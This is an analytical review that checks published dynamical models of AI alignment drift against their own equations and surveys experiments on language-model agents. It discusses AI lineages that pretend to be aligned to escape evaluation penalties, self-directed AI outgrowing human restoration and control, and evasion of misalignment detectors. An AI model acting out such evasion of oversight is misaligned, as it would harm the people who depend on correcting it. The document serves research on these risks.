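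The model follows competing lineages, each a group of AI instances that share a policy, such as one model family. In each generation, an instance either provides a service to people or puts all its resources into replicating itself. Providing the service is the aligned action, and it reduces the instance's number of offspring by a fraction c. Each lineage inherits its aligned share f, the probability that an instance takes the aligned action. The deviation x in the earlier models corresponds to 1 − f, although f describes behaviour, not the values behind it.

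Each generation has probability p of suffering a shock that hits every instance of a lineage at once, such as a fault in its shared weights or a loss of energy supply. Instances then need someone to restore them. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The targeting accuracy s is 1 if people never make a mistake and 1/2 if they don't distinguish between the two. A lineage may also be able to restore some of its own instances.

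### Why a mixture of behaviours wins

With p = 0.05, c = 0.10, perfect targeting and no self-restoration, a fully self-directed lineage dies out at the first shock. A fully aligned lineage survives, but a half-aligned one does better. Over 100 generations with five shocks, the half-aligned lineage's size relative to the fully aligned one grows by a factor of about 170 in the 95 normal generations, because alignment reduces its growth by only half as much. The five shocks each halve that ratio, reducing it by a factor of 32, so the half-aligned lineage ends up about five times as large.

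Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth eventually dominates. Let A be the lineage's own restoration capacity divided by the human one. When people offer only restoration after shocks, and s is above 1/2, the growth-optimal aligned share is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)A/(2s − 1)

The share is 0 if the result is negative and 1 if it is above 1. Lo and Zhao name the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge, p/c, is the value of alignment as insurance, which rises when shocks are frequent and falls when alignment is burdensome. Leakage is the incentive lost because self-directed instances are sometimes restored by mistake and so get the protection without being aligned. Substitution is the incentive lost because the lineage can restore itself. With p = 0.05, c = 0.10, s = 0.95 and A = 0.2,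 the terms are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.21, which leaves an aligned share of 0.24.

If people restore AI systems without distinguishing aligned from unaligned ones, alignment disappears. This happens even if aligned systems make people richer and better able to maintain machines, because every lineage shares that benefit while only the aligned ones are disadvantaged by providing it. Machines' dependence on people is therefore not enough to support Butler's conclusion.

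The formula also limits the aligned share to at most p/c. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, no more than a fifth of the instances are aligned, even with perfect targeting and complete dependence on people. An "aligned equilibrium" in this model can therefore be far from the intended behaviour.

Rewards in normal times can raise the ceiling on alignment. With p = 0.05, c = 0.10, s = 0.95 and no self-restoration, full alignment becomes optimal once people give the instances they favour a reward worth about 6% of an instance's normal resources. Rescuing aligned systems only after a disaster is a much weaker incentive than rewarding them regularly.

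Lo and Zhao write about thresholds and a critical mass, not about bifurcations. The bifurcation labels below are an interpretation of their equations.

### Gradual loss as AI lineages become self-reliant

As A rises, the aligned share falls linearly until it reaches zero. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and perfect targeting, the share is 0.20 at A = 0, 0.10 at A = 0.1, and zero from about A = 0.20. Alignment disappears once lineages can restore themselves only about a fifth as well as people can restore them. When targeting is less accurate, the share reaches zero at a lower A.

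| Targeting accuracy s (p = 0.02, c = 0.10) | Aligned share at A = 0 | A at which alignment disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.855 | 0 | 0 |

Among the earlier models, this one most resembles the gradual transcritical bifurcation in the population without overload. As A rises, the aligned share shrinks to zero, and a wholly self-directed population becomes stable. The resemblance holds only if such a population never produces aligned instances by itself. Otherwise, the sharp corner where the share reaches zero would become a smooth curve. There is no hysteresis, because each value of A has exactly one optimal share. If A falls again, the share recovers, although aligned lineages that have become rare may take a long time to grow back.

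A can rise without technical progress. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance gets less help as the AI population grows. Lo and Zhao show that the outcome depends on whether AI lineages can keep growing without people. In one simulation where they could, alignment eventually vanished for good. In another, where lineages needed people to keep growing, alignment disappeared when the population outgrew human help during long quiet periods, but it returned after the next shocks shrank the population.

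### Sudden loss when self-reliance has a price

So far we have assumed that self-restoration uses no resources. Suppose instead that it draws on the same resources a lineage could use for alignment, and let ζ be the self-restoration capacity that one unit of resources provides. With human restoration capacity set to 1, a unit used for alignment provides (2s − 1)/c of extra restoration, which is 9 for s = 0.95 and c = 0.10.

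While ζ is below 9, the best lineage invests nothing in self-restoration, and with p = 0.05 its aligned share is 0.45. Once ζ exceeds 9, the best aligned share is zero. The lineage still spends about 4.5% of its normal resources on protection, but all of that now goes to protecting itself.

This jump occurs because both kinds of spending do the same job at a constant rate of return, so the lineage puts everything into whichever returns more per unit. Each side of ζ = 9 has a single best policy. Exactly at 9, every mixture with the same total spending does equally well, so the optimal policies form a continuous line, as in the special case of the straight-line rule where every point was an equilibrium. The jump is not a fold, because no stable equilibrium merges with an unstable one and no range of ζ has two stable outcomes.

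The switch therefore causes no hysteresis by itself. If ζ fell from 9.1 back to 8.9, alignment would regain the advantage. Hysteresis would arise only if losing alignment had some further effect. For example, if people lost half of their restoration capacity while no lineage was trying to earn restoration, ζ would have to fall below 4.5 before alignment regained the advantage.

The aligned share stays at 0.45 right up to the threshold, so it can't be used to predict this switch. But the replacement can be slow. At ζ = 10, a lineage that invests in itself grows only about 0.5% faster per generation than the best aligned one, so if it starts with 1% of the population, it takes nearly 1,000 generations on average to reach half.

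### Sudden loss among the people who check

Accurate targeting takes effort that people may stop making. Lo and Zhao divide humanity into careful people, who try to restore only aligned systems, and indiscriminate people, who restore systems without checking whether they are aligned. Both types pass their habit on to their descendants. Being careful slows careful people's own population growth, but they may receive a share of the benefits of aligned AI that indiscriminate people don't get. Without this private benefit, careful people always decline, because they give up growth for alignment that benefits everyone.

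Let σ be the share of careful people. In each human generation, the logarithm of the odds σ/(1 − σ) changes by the private return minus the cost. The private return is proportional to the aligned share of AI systems, which in turn depends on σ. With p = 0.02, c = 0.05, no self-restoration, and careful people who never make mistakes, the aligned share is

f = 0.89 − 0.49/σ

It is zero when σ is below 0.55. Above 0.55, increasing the number of careful people leads to more aligned systems and a higher private return for each careful person.

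There is therefore a critical share of careful people at which the private return equals the cost. Careful people become more common above this share and less common below it, so it is an unstable equilibrium. R denotes the private return when everyone is careful, divided by the cost.

| R | Critical share of careful people |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 |
| 1.25 | 0.86 |
| 1.1 | 0.93 |
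| 1 | 1 |

As R falls to 1, the critical share rises to 1 and meets the equilibrium at which everyone is careful. To see what happens there, let y = 1 − σ be the share of indiscriminate people and T the cost of being careful. For small y and R near 1, the rule is approximately

y(next) = y − T(R − 1)y + 1.2Ty²

This is the transcritical normal form in other units, with a positive squared term, as in the overloaded population. Once R falls below 1, even a small group of indiscriminate people grows, and the squared term speeds this up. The share of careful people then falls from 1 to 0, and aligned AI systems disappear during this decline.

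Raising R afterwards doesn't help, because when fewer than 55% of people are careful, no AI systems are aligned and there is no private return, however valuable an aligned system would be. This is an extreme case of hysteresis. To recover, people would have to bring the careful share above the critical value by other means, or an institution would have to pay for the checking.

As in the population model, the exact exchange depends on perfect copying, which here means careful people never have indiscriminate children. If one in 1,000 of their children turns out indiscriminate and T = 0.05, the two equilibria merge in a fold when R is still about 1.39 and careful people make up about 90% of the population.

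R can also rise while careful people are declining, because aligned systems affect people's lives more as AI becomes more abundant. Lo and Zhao simulate two rates of growth in AI abundance and show that careful people starting from the same intermediate share can either die out or take over, depending on the rate.

The model's assumption that human behaviour is inherited over generations is weak, because a company or a government can decide within a year to fund careful evaluation. The critical share is more convincing if it describes organisations that copy successful competitors, but then the model's numbers would have to come from the rate of copying instead of the birth rate.

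### Enough alignment for people to survive

A positive aligned share may still be too low for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned systems help the human population grow, that self-directed ones harm it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. They derive a required aligned share and show that if the optimal share stays below it, and AI lineages can outgrow people without human help, the human population eventually falls to zero.

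The number of people also affects the aligned share. A larger human population can restore more AI systems, which makes alignment more valuable, and more alignment helps the population grow. Decline reinforces itself in the same way. In one set of simulations, with a required share of 0.32, all runs started from identical conditions and differed only in their random shocks. In one run, five shocks in the first human generation held back the AI population long enough for human growth to raise the aligned share above 0.32, and both populations kept growing. In another, with only one shock, AI expanded too fast and the human population collapsed. Of 1,000 runs, 52% reached the required share within 10 human generations. The same parameter values can therefore lead to two very different outcomes, although neither is an equilibrium, because the populations keep growing or shrinking.

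If AI lineages cannot restore themselves at all, they cannot drive people to extinction. As the human population declines, people become less able to repair AI systems, and shocks reduce the AI population until it does less harm. In this case Butler's argument holds in a limited sense, even when the aligned share is too low for steady human growth.

### Erosion after control ends

While people still decide which AI systems may run, they can put self-directed systems at a disadvantage. Lo and Zhao model this control as a penalty on the offspring of every instance that an evaluation classifies as self-directed. A stronger penalty isn't always better. Suppose that being aligned reduces a system's offspring by 10%, pretending to be aligned reduces them by 15%, and evaluations are wrong 10% of the time. Genuinely aligned systems then have the most offspring only if the penalty is between about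 12% and 56%. If it is weaker, self-directed systems have more, and if it is stronger, mistaken penalties reduce the offspring of aligned systems so much that pretenders have more.

Reliable AI could also weaken human control. In an extension of the model, people keep skills that don't depend on AI only because AI sometimes fails. If those skills reduce a person's offspring by 30% and AI fails in 12% of human generations, selection keeps 40% of people independent. In one of the examples, that is the minimum share needed for the penalty to make alignment advantageous. With fewer failures, people would rely more on AI and lose the ability to restrain it, so correction strength would gradually fall.

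Under Proposition 8, when control ends, the average aligned share moves to whatever value is optimal under the remaining human support, regardless of what control had achieved, as long as a lineage with that value still exists. If the optimal share is zero, the least aligned surviving lineage takes over.

Alignment can erode quickly. If people restore all lineages alike, alignment reduces growth by 5% per AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations per human generation, then the ratio of a fully aligned lineage's size to a fully self-directed one's falls to about 8% of its initial value within one human generation. But if control has made self-directed lineages rare, the population can take far longer to change. In simulations with three settings, the average aligned share was still at least 0.87 over the first human generation after control ended. The long-run values were 0.48, 0.38 and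 0.20, the last of which was too low for human survival. The population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to these values.

At two AI generations a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years. Selection this slow would matter little over the next few decades, unless generations became much shorter or AI systems changed by some faster process. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares such processes and finds that selection can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare, while lineages that learn, or that search among variants of themselves, adapt faster if their learning is effective enough. However, if the evaluation has the wrong target, faster adaptation only brings a lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner. The coevolution model mostly assumes that AI behaviour is already at its optimum in every generation, so it doesn't show whether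 a fast-learning lineage would reach the right behaviour or the wrong one.

### What the model leaves out

The gradual loss depends on instances of a lineage choosing independently, so that some can be aligned while others are not. Copies of one model share their weights and may all respond alike. When Lo and Zhao make all instances of a lineage act together, mixtures lose their advantage and the optimal share is either 0 or 1. With perfect targeting, p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, alignment then drops from full to none when A passes about 0.006, instead of declining from 0.20 to zero between A = 0 and A = 0.20. This drop is again a switch between two optima, without hysteresis.

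Lo and Zhao also acknowledge that selection actually acts through the organisations that build and deploy AI, that their equations for human growth are simplified, and that more capable systems might anticipate selection and act strategically. Nobody has good estimates of the parameters, so Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations from deliberately wide ranges. With AI lineages unable to restore themselves, the aligned share exceeded the required share in 2.4% of the combinations. Loosening four of the ranges together raised this to 99.7%. These percentages describe the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of survival, but they show how little the model can predict without better data.

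Another gap in the coevolution model is that it measures success by long-run growth, which biologists call geometric mean fitness. *On geometric mean fitness* defends the measure against some criticisms but grants that there are real reasons to question it. The title of *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* states one of them. The model treats each lineage as infinitely divisible, so it can't represent a small lineage that dies out by chance before its long-run advantage takes effect.

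The model also puts no limit on AI growth, although chips and electricity are scarce. According to *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, the effects of crowding ultimately dominate average fitness in populations of stable size. If scarcity cut every lineage's offspring by the same proportion, the lineages' ranking would not change, so the formula for the aligned share and the switch at ζ = 9 would still hold, but the results that depend on unlimited AI growth would fail. Alignment vanished for good in one simulation because the AI population grew past the point where human help was worth earning. A limit on computing power that held the population at half that size would keep the aligned share at about 0.24.

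## Other published models of drift, checked against their own equations

In Lo and Zhao's model, the thresholds at which the aligned share reaches zero follow from its stated equations. Several other papers describe drift with equations, and one claims a transcritical bifurcation.

### Drift during self-improvement

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a way to monitor a language model that repeatedly improves its own work. Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and the overall distribution of outputs since the first version. In an appendix they assume that the expected drift x follows the rule

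x(next) = Lx + Lμ

Here μ is the average gain in quality per cycle, and L measures how much drift a given change in quality causes. If L is below 1, the drift settles at Lμ/(1 − L).

This rule is the straight-line baseline with k = 1 − L and d = Lμ. With μ = 0.01, the equilibrium is 0.01 at L = 0.5, 0.09 at L = 0.9 and 0.99 at L = 0.99. The equilibrium rises continuously and without limit as L approaches 1, so the rule describes smooth degradation.

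The appendix doesn't justify the rule. Elsewhere, it assumes that drift changes in each cycle by at most L times the change in quality. This limits how much drift a cycle can add but doesn't shrink the existing drift, so under this assumption alone, drift could grow forever even with L below 1. The factor L in front of x is a separate assumption and the model's only source of correction.

In a related claim in the appendix, Sahoo and colleagues wrongly conclude that their upper limit on drift grows only with the square root of the number of cycles if quality doesn't change on average. The limit adds up the sizes of the changes regardless of their direction, so gains and losses don't cancel, and the limit grows in proportion to the number of cycles.

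In the experiment, Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 coding, mathematics and truthfulness tasks for up to 20 cycles. The index levelled off after three to five cycles at about 0.35 to 0.40, below the alarm threshold of 0.44. The rule doesn't reproduce both the level and the speed of this apparent approach to equilibrium. Quality rose by 0.088 on average over roughly nine cycles, so μ was about 0.01. For drift to settle at 0.35, L would have to be 0.97, and drift would then take about 80 cycles to cover 90% of the distance. An L of 0.6 would give roughly the right speed, but drift would settle at 0.015.

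A likelier explanation is that the index compares each answer with the original one, so any substantial rewrite raises it, including one that corrects a mistake. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model is misaligned, the index measures distance from a misaligned starting point. They also report that 27.5% of tasks converged in one place and 91.5% in another, though their count of 173 out of 189 matches the higher figure. The experiment therefore offers little evidence about whether values drift smoothly.

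*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, contains a simulation of 10,000 agents in which alignment falls with the logarithm of time, so it falls as much between generations 10 and 100 as between generations 100 and 1,000. The decline keeps slowing but never reaches an equilibrium, so the model has no aligned equilibrium that could disappear.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal's model of training has four parameters and includes a misalignment detector, which degrades unless evading it carries a high enough penalty. This resembles the weakening-grip model, but alignment is lost suddenly only if the end state jumps at the critical penalty. They also ran a small fine-tuning experiment, which was inconclusive, and they have doubts about the drift hypothesis.

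### A claimed transcritical bifurcation

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, study what happens when people rely on AI systems that train on what those people write. (They are a different group from the Wu and colleagues who compared unsafe AI agents to an epidemic.) Their model has three variables: human cognitive capacity H, the quality of shared data Q and the capability of AI models M. The parameter u, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which people hand cognitive work to AI. With the control relations that they simulate, and with some constants merged, the rates of change are

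H′ = c₁(1 − u) − c₂uH + r₁

Q′ = c₃H − c₄uM + r₂

M′ = c₅Q − c₆uM + r₃

The constants c₁ to c₆ are positive. The outside inputs r₁, r₂ and r₃ stand for education, data curation and technical innovation.

The paper states that a transcritical bifurcation occurs as u rises. Below a critical value of u, there is supposed to be a stable equilibrium with high capability. Above it, this equilibrium becomes unstable and the system moves to a degenerate state with little diversity.

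The equations don't produce this, because for any fixed u above zero they have only one equilibrium, and an exchange of stability requires two. They are linear and can be solved one at a time. Setting H′ to zero gives a single value of H, setting Q′ to zero then gives a single value of M, and setting M′ to zero gives a single value of Q.

That equilibrium is also stable for every positive u. A disturbance to H decays at the rate c₂u. A disturbance to Q and M has two parts, whose decay rates have sum c₆u and product c₄c₅u. Since both are positive, both parts decay, though they may oscillate.

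The next table sets all six constants to 1 and the outside inputs to zero.

| Reliance u | Equilibrium H and Q | Equilibrium M | Fall in Q if u rises by another 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 90 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 20 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

More reliance lowers all three quantities, as the paper reports, but they fall smoothly. Wu and colleagues place their threshold where the gradient of Q changes most. In the equations, the equilibrium value of Q is A/u + B, with A and B constant. The gradient of this curve changes most at the smallest u plotted, so the location of the threshold depends on where the plot begins.

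In the regime called enhancement, all three quantities grow, largely because they have not had time to reach equilibrium. When u is small, the equilibrium is high and the approach to it is slow. With u = 0.01 and constants of 1, H takes about 230 units of time to cover 90% of the distance to equilibrium, so it is still growing after 50 units. H grows without limit only when u = 0.

None of the three quantities can be negative, so the true system isn't quite linear. Without outside inputs this makes no difference, because the equilibrium values are never negative. But a large innovation input r₃ can push Q down to zero. With r₃ = 0.5 in the example, this happens at u = 2/3. Above that value, Q stays at zero and M settles at 0.5/u. Both curves have a corner at u = 2/3, but neither jumps. This isn't a transcritical bifurcation, which would require an equilibrium with Q = 0 on both sides of the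 threshold. Here that equilibrium exists only above 2/3, because below it Q rises again from zero.

Nonlinear control relations would not support the claim either. The paper lets the damage that AI use does to data quality be any function of u and M, and the contamination of training data be any function of that damage. At an equilibrium, Q′ = 0 still fixes the amount of damage, which fixes the contamination and therefore Q. Only M could have more than one equilibrium value, and only if more capable models did more damage up to some point and less beyond it. Two such equilibria could merge in a fold, but the paper doesn't propose such a relation.

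One remedy Wu and colleagues recommend is raising r₃ through better model architectures. In their equations, this leaves M unchanged in the long run, because Q′ = 0 determines M and r₃ doesn't appear in that equation. It also lowers Q. In the example, r₃ = 0.5 reduces Q by 0.5 wherever Q was at least that high. Education and curation raise both M and Q.

Wu and colleagues call their model minimal and conceptual, and they may still be right that heavy reliance on AI erodes knowledge. To produce a sudden loss, the model would need a feedback it leaves out. For example, if people relied more on AI as their own capacity fell, u would depend on H, and several equilibria could exist.

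### When companies and users both select what survives

Generative models increasingly train on material that earlier models produced and people chose to keep. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes this selection as a game between the Owner, who chooses what a model learns from, and the Public, who choose which of its outputs to share. Each side has fixed preferences, expressed as a reward r for each item. To select an item, a side draws a random pool of candidates and picks one with probability proportional to eʳ. The next model reproduces what the Owner picked, the Public select from its outputs, and the selected outputs join the data for the following round.

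The paper distinguishes three regimes by comparing the content that the Owner and the Public like best. If both have the same favourites, everything else disappears exponentially fast, along with much of the variety. If their favourites only partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If they share no favourites, only the Owner's can survive, and the Public's preferences determine which of them do.

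If these results are right, there is no bifurcation with a jump where the two sides' favourites stop overlapping. In one of the experiments, each side's favourites fill a circle of radius 1 on a plane. As the Public's circle moves away from the Owner's, the overlap shrinks to a single point when the centres are 2 apart. Beyond that distance, the surviving content should be the Owner's favourite closest to the Public's circle, which is the same point. While the circles overlap, any mixture of shared favourites reproduces itself, so the equilibria form a continuous set, and the initial mixture determines which one the system reaches.

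But the result for separate favourites doesn't follow from the selection rule. Suppose there are only two kinds of content, A and B. The Owner values A slightly more than B, by 0.1, and the Public value B much more than A, by 1. According to the paper, only A should survive. With large pools, the Owner's selection multiplies the ratio of B to A by about 0.90 and the Public's selection multiplies it by about 2.72. The ratio grows by a factor of 2.46 per round, so B takes over.

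This calculation assumes that the Owner's next pool comes from what the Public kept. If that pool came directly from the model's outputs, the Owner alone would decide what survives. The Public would then have no influence when favourites overlap, which contradicts the result for that regime. Falahati and colleagues put the proofs in an extended version of the paper, where a further condition may reconcile the two results.

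Their text experiment doesn't settle the matter. They repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, while the Owner and the Public selected sentences by length. When the two had different preferences, the sentences settled at around four words, although the Public wanted five or six. The paper gives the Owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and the outcome fits only the second range.

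### A bifurcation within the alignment game

Small pools make the outcome depend on the starting mixture, which the paper does not analyse. Suppose both sides compare two candidates at a time, and the Owner picks A in 60% of the pairs that contain one of each. If x is the share of B, the Owner's selection changes it to

x − 0.2x(1 − x)

The Public's selection then adds a similar term with a plus sign, which has the same form as the spread of drifted values in the population model. If the Public pick B in 60% of mixed pairs, the two preferences are equally strong. When either kind of content is rare, it loses a fifth of its share in one selection and gains a fifth in the other, so it declines by about 4% per round (0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96). Both extremes are therefore stable, and an unstable equilibrium separates them.

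| Mixed pairs in which the Public pick B | Content that survives |
|---|---|
| Below 58.3% | A |
| 59% | B if its share starts above 0.79, otherwise A |
| 60% | B if its share starts above 0.52, otherwise A |
| 61% | B if its share starts above 0.29, otherwise A |
| 62% | B if its share starts above 0.09, otherwise A |
| Above 62.5% | B |

When the Public's preference for B reaches 62.5%, the unstable equilibrium reaches x = 0 and a population consisting only of A loses its stability in a transcritical bifurcation. Because the branch bends backwards, B then takes over completely once a little of it appears. A can return from a small remnant only if the Public's preference for B falls below 58.3%. If A is the content that the developers intend, this is a sudden loss with hysteresis. As the pools grow, the range in which both extremes are stable shrinks and eventually disappears.

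If models occasionally produce a kind of content that has vanished from their data, a fold replaces the transcritical bifurcation at each end of the range, as it does with imperfect copying. But the game describes selection among pieces of content, so it applies to a model's values only if training on the content passes those values on.

### An aligned equilibrium that weak control destabilises

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, comes closer to values that drift as human control weakens. The model describes a fleet of AI agents, each with its own goal. People pull every goal towards a target at the rate γ, while agents whose goals help them gain resources come to carry more weight in the fleet. For a goal that can vary along only one dimension, let x be the deviation of the weighted average goal from the target. Then

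x′ = −γx + Vg

where V is the variance of goals among the agents, and g is the extra growth that an agent gains per unit of deviation. If Vg is constant, the equilibrium deviation is Vg/γ, which is the baseline formula d/k. Qian adds that the equilibrium is stable only if γ exceeds the rate at which Vg increases with the deviation.

This condition identifies when stability is lost, but the kind of loss depends on how Vg curves, which the condition does not specify. If Vg = 0.01 + 0.2x, the equilibrium is 0.01/(γ − 0.2), which grows smoothly and without limit as γ falls to 0.2. If Vg also contains a term 0.25x², the equilibrium merges with an unstable one at x = 0.2 when γ falls to 0.3, and both vanish in a fold. Removing the constant 0.01 but keeping the quadratic term makes x = 0 an equilibrium for every γ, and it loses its stability in a transcritical bifurcation at γ = 0.2.

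Qian argues that developers should work on incentives (g) first, because stronger control only opposes a pull that better incentives would remove. The fold example partly supports this. Cutting the constant from 0.01 to 0.0025 lowers the threshold from 0.3 to 0.25, but to lower it below 0.2, developers would also have to reduce the extra pull that comes with further drift.

A lasting deviation also requires a continuing source of differences between agents' goals, which Qian's equations don't contain. Control pulls each agent's goal all the way to the target, and selection only changes how much weight each agent carries, so both V and the average deviation eventually fall to zero. To keep V above zero, new agents with different goals would have to keep arriving, or training would have to keep introducing errors. Qian's own test on frontier models found no spread of goals among capable agents,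 so the formula for the remaining deviation had nothing to predict, and Qian now claims it only as a mathematical result.

### Folds in human ability and knowledge

Two models of how AI affects people, rather than of AI systems' values, include the kind of feedback that Wu and colleagues left out. One is *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, the source of the earlier two-variable example of a fold. In this model, AI's influence depends on the ratio of machine capability to human ability. As human ability falls, this ratio rises and AI use has a stronger effect, which makes the equations nonlinear.

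This feedback doesn't always produce a fold. If AI use weakens only the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, a fold appears in the range studied only if the maximum weakening is at least 1.234 times that contribution's original strength. If it weakens only the contribution of knowledge to reasoning, the threshold is 2.605 times. Nobody has measured these effects over many years of AI use, so the paper varies their strength instead of estimating it.

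The same model can also lose its equilibrium through a Hopf bifurcation, in which the equilibrium gives way to a repeating cycle. If AI use makes knowledge hinder reasoning while reasoning still builds knowledge, the two can begin to oscillate. In one example, a full cycle takes 31.5 years. A developer who looked only for folds and transcritical bifurcations would miss this.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a loss of shared knowledge. People who work on their own problems also add to what their community knows. Accurate personal advice from AI reduces their reason to make that effort, so less shared knowledge accumulates. This makes further effort less worthwhile, because general knowledge helps people use what they learn about their own situation.

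If effort responds strongly enough to these incentives, the model can have two steady states, one with a high level of knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI advice enlarges the basin of attraction of the zero-knowledge state. Beyond a certain accuracy, the high-knowledge state disappears, as in a fold bifurcation, and knowledge collapses from any starting point. Better sharing of human knowledge shrinks the zero-knowledge basin, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that deliberately making AI advice less precise can prevent collapse. If AI systems can also generate some useful knowledge without human effort, the collapsed state retains part of the stock of knowledge.

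None of these models, and seemingly no other published model, derives a fold in the values of AI systems across generations. A fold in human knowledge could still cause a sudden loss of alignment, because people need knowledge and skill to correct AI systems. If a collapse in reviewers' knowledge cut the correction strength k from 0.4 to 0.1, the equilibrium deviation would jump from 0.25 to 1, even in the straight-line baseline. Restoring the previous accuracy of AI advice might not bring the reviewers' knowledge back, so the loss of alignment could show hysteresis even though the equation for the AI systems has none.

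## What experiments with language models show

No experiment has yet followed the values of an AI lineage through a bifurcation. The closest measurement of a saddle-node boundary in language models concerns the simpler case of opinions that agents state when they can see what the rest of a group thinks. Other experiments follow behaviour through repeated interaction, fine-tuning or training on a predecessor's output, but none lowers the strength of correction and then raises it again.

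### Opinions in a population of agents

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues simulated populations of 50 agents that all ran on the same language model. Each agent supported one of two opposing opinions, such as globalism and nationalism or coffee and tea. At every step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it the current opinions of the other 49 and asked which of the two opinions it would support. Agents had no memory of earlier steps, including their own previous answers. The study covered nine models and 100 opinion pairs.

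Let m be the balance of opinion, which is 1 when everyone supports the first opinion and −1 when everyone supports the second. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed one S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The conformity β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and the bias h measures the model's own preference. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split population chooses the favoured opinion 60% of the time. If 80% of the others hold the opposite opinion, that share falls to 12%.

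The population is in equilibrium when the agents' answers reproduce the balance they see:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

| Bias h (β = 2) | Stable majority with the bias | Unstable equilibrium | Stable majority against the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.97 | −0.20 | −0.93 |
| 0.20 | 0.98 | −0.43 | −0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | −0.59 | −0.80 |
| 0.27 | 0.99 | none | none |

As h rises, the majority against the bias merges with the unstable equilibrium, and both vanish. At the merger the slope of the right-hand side, β(1 − m²), equals 1. Solving this for m and substituting the result into the equilibrium equation gives the boundary:

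h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

The critical bias is 0.14 at β = 1.5, 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3. When β is 1 or less, there is only one equilibrium.

A second stable state appears at this boundary, but the majority that follows the bias exists on both sides of it. In the weakening-grip model, the boundary corresponds to k = 0.260, where the drifted equilibrium appears as correction weakens, rather than k = 0.179, where the aligned equilibrium vanishes.

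More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the two-state region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues then tested the region's boundary by taking 20 random pairs for each model and running ten populations per pair, each starting with 95% of the agents against the bias. The boundary correctly separated the pairs whose populations stayed against the bias from those whose populations returned to it.

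Populations of Gemma agents that started evenly split tended to settle on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% of the agents began with "biological sex classification", nearly every population settled on that instead. Gemma populations always settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting balance.

To measure hysteresis, the researchers added agents with fixed opinions, which act like an external field on a magnet. They moved in steps from 30 fixed agents holding one opinion to 30 holding the other, and then back. For Gemma and the gender pair, the ordinary agents switched at different points in each direction, so either opinion could hold the majority with the same number of fixed agents. Across all the models, the observed switching points clustered around the predicted ones.

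Delay may explain some of the gap between the two paths. Each setting lasted 75 update steps. If each step updates one agent, as in the other simulations, the average agent answered only 1.5 times before the setting changed. Better evidence for two stable states comes from the runs that started with 95% of agents against the bias, and from runs in which the new majority remained after the fixed agents had gone.

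De Marzo and colleagues found a similar curve P(m) when they changed the sampling temperature, the wording of the prompt and the group size (from 20 to 500), although different wording moved some pairs across the boundary. Since the agents have no memory and each agent sees all the others, the population's behaviour follows almost directly from this curve. The experiments therefore show how individual models respond to a majority, and the fold is a mathematical consequence of that response.

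The experiments also measure opinions within a population rather than values passed across generations, and no model's weights change. "Aligned" means only that a population agrees with the model's bias, and a bias between coffee and tea has nothing to do with anyone's intentions. The models that can reason before answering did so minimally or not at all. Agents that reasoned at length or remembered their earlier positions might conform less.

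### Does experience tip an agent out of alignment?

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) claim in *Alignment Tipping Process*, first released in October 2025, that agents learning from their own experience undergo a "phase transition" away from their trained behaviour. In one experiment, an agent solved up to five easy mathematics problems and then attempted a hard one. It could write code at a cost of 0.7 or reason without code at a cost of 0.2. The easy problems didn't need code, and the record of past rewards stayed in the prompt. Training had encouraged some versions of the model to use code, through either direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

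| Easy problems beforehand | Qwen3-4B | With DPO | With GRPO | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2% | 59.2% | 57.3% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 52.9% | 58.6% | 41.4% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 38.2% | 45.2% | 32.5% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 36.9% | 26.8% | 45.9% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 37.6% | 22.3% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 24.8% | 28.7% | 17.2% | 47.1% |

The percentages show how often each model used code on the 157 hard problems. Han and colleagues place the sharpest drop in the Qwen models between two and three easy problems, but in their figures it comes earlier in all three. A constant loss of 21% per easy problem matches the GRPO column to within four percentage points, about the sampling error for 157 problems. The decline looks cumulative, with no sign of a threshold. GPT-4.1-mini lost about 11 percentage points after the first easy problem and then barely changed.

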